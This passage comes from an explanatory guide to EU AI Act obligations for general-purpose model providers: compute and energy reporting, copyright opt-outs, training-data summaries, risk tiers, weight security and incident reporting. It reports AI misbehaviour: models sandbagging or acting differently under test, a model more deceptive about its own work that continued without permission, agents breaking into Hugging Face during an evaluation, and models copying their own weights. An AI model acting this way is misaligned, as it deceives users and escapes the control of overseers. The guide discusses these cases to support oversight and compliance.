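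The compute figure alone is a poor guide to energy use. The example assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, but this doesn't mean they draw 40% of their full power, because they also draw power while moving data and waiting. Chip-hours are a better starting point, and a company that rents its chips can find them on its invoices. This run used 11.8 million chip-hours, at about 1.26 kilowatt-hours each with the widest boundary.

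The Commission consulted on these questions in April and May 2026, for a study that may also lead to an energy label for AI, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the consultation was also aimed at suppliers of components and services. These suppliers often have power data that the developer lacks, but the AI Act still requires the model's provider to do the reporting.

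### What open-source developers can leave out

Providers of some open-source models do not have to produce either part of the form, so they need not report energy use. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, but need not publish the training data.

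A model does not qualify for the exemption just because its weights can be downloaded. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large users to obtain separate permission. Charging for access also rules out the exemption.

The exemption mainly saves a developer the work of writing and updating the documentation form. An exempt developer must still cooperate with the authorities, and it needs a dataset inventory for the training summary. Models with systemic risk are never exempt, so a developer whose model is near 10^25 FLOP still needs reliable run logs to show that the model is below the threshold, or to write the documentation if it is above.

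### Finding and obeying copyright opt-outs

EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. Under Article 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790, a company may copy works for this purpose if it has lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out by reserving the right. For content on the web, the opt-out should be machine-readable. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting these opt-outs.

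The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided whether the exception covers the training of generative models. Its first case on generative AI and copyright, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher's news articles and Google's Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concludes that training involves copying protected works, and that the general test for copyright exceptions gives no reason to interpret this one differently. The opinion does not bind the Court. It also treats the questions about training as hypothetical and inadmissible, so the judgment may leave them open. Until the Court rules, a developer that relies on the exception should treat a valid opt-out as ending its permission to copy.

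Providers that sign the Code's copyright chapter make more specific commitments. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains that their crawlers must respect technical protections and exclude sites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently on a commercial scale. According to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI code*, signatories also take measures to stop their models reproducing protected training material, prohibit infringing uses in their terms, and appoint a contact for rights holders' complaints.

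The most familiar opt-out is robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a website. Before a crawler requests any pages, it downloads this file and looks for rules that name it, or for general rules if there are none. It then skips the web addresses those rules exclude. Because a publisher can change the file at any time, the developer should save a dated copy with the crawler log. Otherwise the developer may be unable to show later that it had permission on the day it collected a page.

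This can fail in several ways:

- **The rights holder does not control the site.** Only a site's operator can edit its robots.txt. A musician whose songs are on a streaming platform cannot opt out this way, and a photographer cannot block copies on other people's sites. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, considers the file unsuitable for content on third-party platforms for this reason.
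- **The site's operator does not know the crawler's name.** An operator that wants to admit search engines but exclude AI training needs to know which crawlers do which.
- **The crawler ignores the file.** Robots.txt is an instruction, not a lock, and a crawler can also give a false name.
- **The opt-out comes too late.** A publisher that changes its file today does not remove its articles from a dataset that someone compiled last year.
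- **The crawler does not recognise the format.** The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* lists four alternatives to robots.txt: TDMRep, TDM·AI, C2PA and IPTC PLUS. Some of them attach the opt-out to the work itself, for instance in an image file's metadata. That helps when the work moves to another site, unless the new site strips the metadata. A crawler that checks only robots.txt will miss it in either case.

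The Code commits signatories to follow robots.txt and other "appropriate" machine-readable protocols. COMMUNIA and rights holders had pressed for a stronger commitment to protocols other than robots.txt than earlier drafts contained. The Commission consulted on a common list of protocols that would count, which it plans to review at least every two years, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. A list would make it hard for a developer to claim that it could not recognise an opt-out, but would not help with crawlers that ignore opt-outs or with existing datasets.

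The Code is also weak on ready-made datasets. The European Commission's copyright chapter applies the opt-out commitment to crawlers that a signatory operates or has others operate on its behalf. The commitment doesn't cover downloading an existing dataset, so a developer that does this should ask whoever compiled the dataset which opt-outs they respected and on what dates.

### What the public summary must disclose

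The public summary covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, and all data, whether or not copyright protects it. A provider must publish it by the time the model reaches the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model publicly. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires different amounts of detail for different sources:

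| Source | What the provider must publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether such licences exist, and for which types of data | Names of licensors and works |
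| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Individual pages and works; the remaining domains |
| User data | Whether the provider trained on conversations with its model or on data from its other services, and which services | Amount of data |
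| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose AI models that generated it, if they are on the market; information about any others | Amount of data |

Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% of domain names or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. After scraping two million domains, a large company would have to list 200,000 of them and a small one 1,000. The ranking depends on the amount of content, so a local newspaper or a poet's website is likely to be missing from either list even if the developer used everything on it.

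Scraped data that someone else compiled counts as a public dataset. The main example is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A developer that uses it can name the archive and link to it without listing domains, but a developer that collects the same pages with its own crawler has to publish a list of the domains.

The template is stricter about distillation than the compute rules are, because it requires a developer to name the larger model if that model is on the market. The Commission requires little information about licensed data because the rights holders already know about the agreement.

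If a provider trains the model further, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the content materially. One summary may cover several models if its content would be identical for all of them. For a model on the market before 2 August 2025, the provider may leave gaps where the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, but it has to say so and explain why.

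### How complete the published summaries are

In 2025 the largest developers did not use the template. OpenAI and Google included very brief descriptions of training data with GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and Mistral added a section to its technical documentation, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for scoring the summaries. It divides the template into 242 checks, scores each as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and gives important items more weight. The scores produce two percentages, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it). One researcher scored each summary and a second verified the scores.

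A search in January 2026 found only four training data summaries, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The other three summaries scored between 82% and 88% for transparency. Microsoft's document, for Phi-4, scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. In answer to the question of whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft said only that it follows the laws on personal information.

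Many more summaries appeared once the Commission could enforce the duty. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, covers the 39 found by 7 August 2026. Their average grade was about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl but not which dated version. No provider named the specific websites it crawled, and some, including Mistral, did not give their crawlers' names, which publishers need in order to block them.

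The AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Only 10 of the 64 have at least a B+ on both measures, and they come from smaller organisations such as Pleias, Hugging Face and Bria AI. Another 27 have a D+ or worse for usefulness, including all the graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In August the lab had found only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but the list now also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

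The lab counts 46 more models that appear to need a summary but for which it found none. Some of these omissions may be lawful, because one summary can cover several models and older models don't need one until August 2027.

The grades measure how well a provider filled in the template, and outsiders usually cannot check whether the answers are true. The researchers also count optional fields, so a company can lose points without breaking the law. Bria's grade is high partly because it uses only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information. However, a provider that scraped the web itself and left out its crawler names or domain list has omitted information the template expressly requires.

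### How much detail is enough

Many rights holders think the template demands too little even when a provider completes it properly. In *AI* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists joins other media and creative groups in criticising the final version, and accuses the Commission of giving in to large technology companies. Rights holders' main difficulty is proving that a developer copied their work, and without that proof they have little prospect of winning a case about training. In *Like Company*, for example, Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that the publisher's articles had been used to train Gemini.

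The Commission says the Act requires a summary, which need not be technically detailed. To protect trade secrets, it lets providers keep the exact mix of their data sources confidential. The AI Office will check whether a provider has completed the summary template correctly, but not whether the provider used a particular work for training.

Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, objects more broadly to strengthening rights holders' position at the training stage. Biga argues that easier access to data brings economic gains and that copyright still protects creators against what a trained model generates. That protection does little for a publisher whose articles made a model more useful but never appeared in its answers.

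The Commission's notice may already contain a workable compromise. It recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is not on the published list. If this were compulsory, a newspaper could find out whether a developer had used its site, and the developer would reveal very little about its overall data mix. To answer reliably, the developer would need crawler logs that it can search by domain, and a similar index for any web archive it downloaded.

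The AI Office can already demand the details the template requires. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

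## Assessing and reducing the risks of the most capable models

Article 55 of the Act, as the European Commission summarises it, also requires a provider whose model has systemic risk to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including red-teaming. The provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks to the EU that could come from developing, selling or using the model. The same article requires the provider to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

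The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) turns the article into a procedure that signatories agree to follow.

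### From notification to release

Suppose the developer of the example model, with its 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, has signed the Code and plans a release on 1 July 2027. Its schedule could look like this:

| Date | What the company does | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Estimates that training will exceed 10^25 FLOP | |
| By 18 January | Notifies the Commission | Notification |
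| By 15 February | Approves its safety framework | Full framework, within five business days |
| 1 March to 29 April | Trains the model and runs quick tests at planned points | |
| May and June | Carries out the full risk assessment, adds safeguards and decides whether to release | |
| 1 July | Releases the model | Model Report |
| By 1 January 2028 | Reassesses the model if it is still among the company's most capable | Updated Model Report |

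The framework describes how the company manages risk across all its models. It covers the tests the company runs during training, the levels of risk it accepts, the safeguards it will add as models improve, and who is responsible for what. The Model Report shows how the company applied the framework to one model. After a release, the company reviews the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework still works.

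The tests during training can be short and automated. The developer in the example could run them after each third of training, or about every 20 days. If a result is surprising, the developer should assess the model more deeply without waiting for training to end.

A company can do without outside evaluators for a given risk if its new model is no more dangerous than an older "safe reference model" it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must have no other reason to expect more risk. The company must also know the reference model well. For a competitor's model, it would need the weights and everything else required for a full assessment. A start-up training its first large model would therefore find this exemption hard to use, even if its model were years behind the most advanced ones.

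### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model could make it much easier to carry out an attack, or make an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding software flaws automatically.
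- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company also has to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy, public mental health or democratic processes. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, then estimates its probability and severity. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, this goes beyond usual industry practice, which is to measure what a model can do without estimating the resulting risk.

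A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose 200 groups attempt a certain kind of attack each year, and 1% succeed without AI. If the model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected number of successful attacks rises from two to six. If safeguards prevent the model from helping 80% of the groups, the figure is 2.8:

**200 × (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3%) = 2.8**

A company can measure the increase from 1% to 3% in an experiment that compares people working with and without the model, and it can also test the safeguards. The number of groups is much harder to know, but it affects the result just as much. The Code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", as well as numbers. Words often avoid false precision, but they make it harder for the AI Office to see which assumption matters most.

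### Risk tiers and safety margins

The company compares its findings with risk tiers it defined in advance. Each tier describes a measurable level of capability and may also take into account the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. For each of the four mandatory risks, at least one tier must lie above the model's present level. The framework describes which safeguards the company will need when a model reaches each tier.

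OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive this rating, which required stronger safeguards.

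The Code requires a safety margin, so a company should act before a test score reaches the limit. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that fail. Suppose a company's next cyber tier begins at a 20% success rate on a set of 50 difficult intrusion tasks, and the example model completes six of them, or 12%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 24%, so the model may already have passed the limit. If the company had chosen to act at 10%, it would now have to introduce the safeguards for the higher tier. The margin must be appropriate for the risk, but the Code does not set a width.

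The company must judge each risk separately and decide whether the overall risk is acceptable. If the overall risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce it and repeat the assessment before continuing to develop, sell or use the model. If the model is already on sale, the company may have to restrict access to it or withdraw it.

### Forecasting the next tier

For each risk that has tiers, the framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions.

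To continue the example, suppose the company's best score on the intrusion tasks has doubled every six months. The time until the score rises from 12% to 20% would be:

**6 × log₂(20 / 12) ≈ 4.4 months**

If the true success rate is only 6%, the model would reach the tier in about 10 months on the same trend. If it is 24%, the model has already reached it. The company should therefore report a range from now to about 10 months away, and explain why it expects the doubling to continue. A new training method could make the whole range wrong.

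These forecasts are useful because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level, and the company confirmed this on 1 September. A company that waits for its tests to show that a model has reached a tier may have only weeks to prepare.

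Signatories may also draw on surveys and forecasts that they produce with other providers. They already meet in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. According to the European Commission, the taskforce exists to make the application of the Code coherent. A shared forecast would make it harder for one company to pick convenient assumptions. However, each company defines its own tiers, so the same rise in capability could reach a new tier at one company but not at another.

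### Finding out what the model can really do

All these decisions depend on evaluations, and a poor evaluation usually makes a model look less capable than it is. The Code therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning systematic work to bring out the model's full ability. Testers must match the resources of people who might misuse the model and give it the same tools it will have in real products.

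Several technical choices can change the result:

- **Number of attempts.** A model that completes an intrusion in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. A test with a single attempt tells the company little about a patient attacker.
- **Tools and computation.** The model may do much better if it can run code, search the web or work on a problem for longer.
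- **Safeguards during the test.** A model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it. Testers need a version with as few safeguards as possible.
- **Fine-tuning.** An attacker who obtains the weights can train the model further, so testers should try this as well.
- **Leaked questions.** If test questions were in the training data, the score may be too high. Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) points out that training data can contaminate public benchmarks.

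A harder problem is that a model may detect when it is being tested. It could then perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in real use. The Code counts both as deception and requires testers to minimise the risk of either.

Sandbagging is probably the easier of the two to detect. If a little fine-tuning on similar tasks raises the score sharply, the original score was too low, either because the model sandbagged or because the testers failed to draw out its full ability. No comparable method reveals how a model will behave when it does not detect a test. Testers can make the test environment more realistic or read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before answering, but that text may not reveal everything. Campus Technology reports that, after testing Astra, OpenAI concluded that audits of a model's behaviour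 should not depend only on its chain of thought.

Evidence from actual use can fill part of this gap, but it becomes available only after customers have the model. At a taskforce meeting in July 2026, the AI Office explained how providers could use such evidence to supplement tests before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

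### Safeguards and outside evaluators

The company chooses its own safeguards, but they must withstand deliberate attack and suit the way it distributes the model. It can filter dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or monitor the model's inputs and outputs. It can also release the model in stages. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

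Monitoring and staged access work only while the company controls the model. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model without the company's filters and train it to stop refusing requests. The company would then have to show that the risk is acceptable even without those safeguards.

Refusals can also be fragile when the company does control the model. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the format of a harmful request, but not its meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20%. A company that tests each request in only one form would miss this. Companies should also measure how often attackers still succeed, because knowing that a new model resists them better than the last one isn't enough to estimate risk.

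Qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model for each systemic risk, unless the shortcut for similarly safe models applies. They must be financially and operationally independent of the company and have expertise in both the risk and model testing. The company must give them enough access, computing power and time. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so the developer in the example would need to find its evaluators well before training ends.

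If the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, it may go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when making its decision. This exception is necessary because few people can test a model for biological or nuclear risks. But it also gives companies less reason to help increase the supply of evaluators. The AI Office could discourage misuse by checking when the search began and why the company rejected each candidate.

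### The Model Report and what follows release

In the Model Report, the company justifies releasing the model. It explains why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used and what could invalidate its reasoning. It also compares the risks with and without safeguards, and includes the results of relevant evaluations and any available reports by outside evaluators. For each relevant evaluation, the company adds at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can use these to check, for instance, whether the model failed at a task or a software error stopped the test.

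The report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest (until 22 July in the example). The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, so the AI Office may not see the evidence until the model is already on sale. It can still evaluate the model and take action later.

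After release, the company must watch for signs that its assessment was wrong, such as new ways around its safeguards. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, including both versions' chains of thought where available. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

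The company updates the report when something seriously undermines its case for release. Otherwise, it updates the report every six months for its most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will be on the market within a month. It has to complete a new assessment before releasing a significant change, such as further training or access to new tools.

Outsiders see much less than the AI Office, which makes it hard for them to measure how well companies follow the Code. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive information. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a safety framework template that separates passages based on legal texts from METR's own additions. Readers could use it as a checklist for a company's framework.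 But the template does not score any company, and a summary may omit details needed to score one fairly, such as the exact limit of a tier or the number of attempts in a test.

### Models used only inside the company

A model can cause harm before anyone sells it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to make its training infrastructure more secure. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the lesson of the break-in was that a company cannot rely only on isolation to keep a very capable model contained. The company now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

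If a company intends to release a model, the Code also applies before release. The company must assess the model's risks throughout development and may continue only if the risks are acceptable. These duties also cover internal versions of a model already on the market if they count as the same model.

The law is less clear about a model that a company does not plan to release. Under the Commission's criteria for internal use, a model that handles a company's customer service would probably count as placed on the market, because it is essential to a service for others. A model that only helps staff with basic research probably would not, because the Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research.

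Many real uses fall between these two. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. If a company kept such a supervising model to itself, the model would arguably be essential to the product it helped create. The Commission's guidance does not settle the question. The Code requires each Model Report to describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which gives the AI Office some information. But a company could use a powerful model internally for months before it had to submit that report. During this time, the model might have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems than it would have after release.

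### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was also more deceptive, for instance about what it had or hadn't done. It more often went beyond what users had authorised, by continuing without permission and sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

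The second problem was closely related to the model's main strength. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Under the Code, both problems would be propensities that contribute to the risk of losing control. A tier based only on capability could have missed them, because a model can deceive people more often without becoming any better at it. The Code allows but does not require companies to include propensities in their tiers, and this case is a good argument for including them.

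EU law probably had little to do with the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed it to the model's behaviour in the company's own tests. OpenAI also had no European approval to wait for, as Constantin (2026) had noted a few weeks earlier in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the AI Act, but the company still uses its Preparedness Framework to define its approach to the most serious risks, and that approach sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

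The Code would still have made a release harder to justify. A signatory in OpenAI's position would have had to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable even though the model had become more deceptive. Keeping the model inside the company would not have been enough if the risk was unacceptable there too. Jain similarly said that development must be safe both within the company and after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

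### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The Code lets each company set the limits on acceptable risk that it will later apply to its own models. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to set them generously. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that providers choose their own limits, but says they must do so in advance and so cannot adjust them to suit a particular release.

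This does constrain signatories, but less than CSET suggests. A signatory may revise its framework, as long as it records the reasons and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. Some frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let a company relax its limits when a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. If several companies had such clauses, one careless release could let all of them do so. CADE reports that at the July meeting, the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

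A limit chosen in advance can still be lax. Levy and Perl point out that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in numbers. They propose that a public authority set a maximum probability of failure and that statistical tests show whether a system stays below it. Aviation already uses such limits. The probability that a critical function such as flight control fails must be no more than 10^-9 per hour.

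Levy and Perl designed their method mainly for high-risk AI systems, such as automatic braking in cars, and it would be hard to apply to systemic risks. It measures how a system responds to random variations in its input, whereas many of the worst risks come from people who deliberately search for weaknesses. Testing also cannot prove that a failure is extremely rare. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without one.

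An authority could still set limits on measurable results, such as the success rate on a common set of intrusion tasks. Companies would then have less freedom to choose convenient tiers, but someone would have to replace the tasks regularly as models improved or the questions leaked. Until such limits exist, the best check on a company's criteria is that the AI Office can read the full framework and ask why a tier begins at 20% rather than 10%.

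## Protecting model weights and reporting serious incidents

Article 55, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, also requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The main danger is theft of the weights. A thief can bypass the provider's safeguards as easily as someone who downloads an open model, and the provider cannot recall a stolen copy.

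The Act does not define "adequate". ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* says protection should, if appropriate, cover the model's entire life cycle. The recital also lists dangers to consider, such as accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and theft, and suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. The Code of Practice contains more specific measures, and its full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

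### Which attackers to plan for

A signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others the company expects. The Code describes the non-state outsiders as about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company.

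This description closely matches the third of five attacker categories in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The report pairs each category with a security level (SL) at which a company can probably stop attackers of that category.

| Level | Attackers | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
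| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

In practice, a signatory needs something close to SL3, although the Code does not require a particular level. The signatory's Model Report must explain how far its measures follow relevant standards or guidance, such as RAND's report.

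The Code is vaguer about states, which could be among the "other expected threat actors". Companies must consider their models' current and future capabilities, and a company whose model can find and exploit unknown software flaws would struggle to argue that no intelligence agency wants it. But SL4 means defending against ten times as many people with ten times the budget, and the Code lets the company decide when that becomes necessary.

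### The security measures

The Code lists specific measures, which companies can introduce in stages as a model becomes more capable. A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change in its Model Report.

The company first needs a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights, because large models are copied many times. At two bytes per parameter, the example model with 190 billion parameters takes up 380 gigabytes. If its developer saved a copy every two hours during the 60-day training run, it would have 720 copies before release, and every data centre that runs the model for customers would add more. The company must also set up alerts for copying to devices it does not manage.

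Companies encrypt the weights in storage and in transit as appropriate, and keep the keys in a dedicated security chip. Encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running, because the processor needs them in readable form. The Code therefore allows decryption only for legitimate use and only into memory that loses its contents when powered off. Where appropriate, companies should also run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter.

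Only people and software that need the weights should have access to them. The company must explicitly authorise each person or program, require multi-factor authentication, and check the list of who and what has access at least every six months. It must also review the software interfaces that can reach the weights. Most employees can do their work by sending requests to a model, so they don't need access to the weights.

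Limits on outgoing data give the company time to notice a theft. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy the example model in about five minutes. With a limit of one megabyte per second, it would take 4.4 days:

**380,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 380,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 days**

Such a limit helps only if somebody responds to the alert within those days, and it has to leave room for normal traffic. This is fairly easy for a text model, since a million tokens per second is only about four megabytes a second, but harder for a video model or for training across several data centres.

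Measures against insiders include background checks, training in recognising and reporting suspicious behaviour, and periodic integrity tests of staff. The Code also counts AI models as possible insiders. A company must isolate its models so that they cannot copy their own weights, and check training data for signs of tampering.

Finally, the company has to test whether these protections work by having its own or hired testers attack them frequently and by rewarding outsiders who report flaws. It also needs a security team that monitors its networks and responds to alerts. The Code calls for independent external reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. This is a weak point, because a company with poor security may also be poor at judging its own expertise.

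### When protection may end

A signatory must protect a model until it publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. Giving one customer a copy to run on the customer's own servers is not publication, so the signatory should require the customer to protect that copy too.

The Code also exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open models improve, more older closed models will qualify. A company should be careful with this exemption if its model is weaker overall but better at something dangerous, such as designing pathogens. Article 55 itself contains no such exemption.

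### What companies have said about their security

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it had strengthened its security against attackers such as organised criminals and corporate spies, but it did not claim to be protected against state programmes that specifically target the company. This level of protection is roughly RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels directly, but as recommendations for models that reach certain capabilities, not as claims about the security the company has achieved.

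Both statements predate today's models, but the AI Office should have newer information because each Model Report has to describe all the security measures in place. The European Commission also announced on 1 September that it had asked more than 30 AI companies for further information, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission wants evidence of how companies prevent theft by people and other AI systems.

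### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
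- infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition was written for AI systems, and it is often unclear how to apply it to a model. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises draft Commission guidance on similar harms, but only for high-risk AI systems. The draft, the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), says it does not cover the Article 55 duty. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered.

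The Code does set deadlines, which depend on the type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

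Cybersecurity breaches are not on the Act's list of harms. A breach that damages no property and affects nobody's rights might therefore fall outside the legal definition, even though the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting it. A signatory should report it anyway, since it has promised to follow the Code.

These deadlines run from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Weekends appear to count, because the Code sets these deadlines in days but others in business days. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, is bound only by the Act's general standard of reporting "without undue delay". Other countries' laws set their own deadlines, so one incident may require several reports.

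### The records and staff needed to meet the deadlines

The first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. The company also explains what it has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do. It can leave gaps if it points them out. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It then has 60 days to send a final report, which includes an analysis of the root cause.

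The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. It also explains that companies need to keep records before an incident happens, because information about the lead-up is often scattered and easy to lose or overwrite.

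For an AI agent, useful records include:

- the exact version of the model, its instructions and its safeguards
- the inputs, outputs and chain of thought, and every use of a tool
- network traffic and any use of passwords or other credentials
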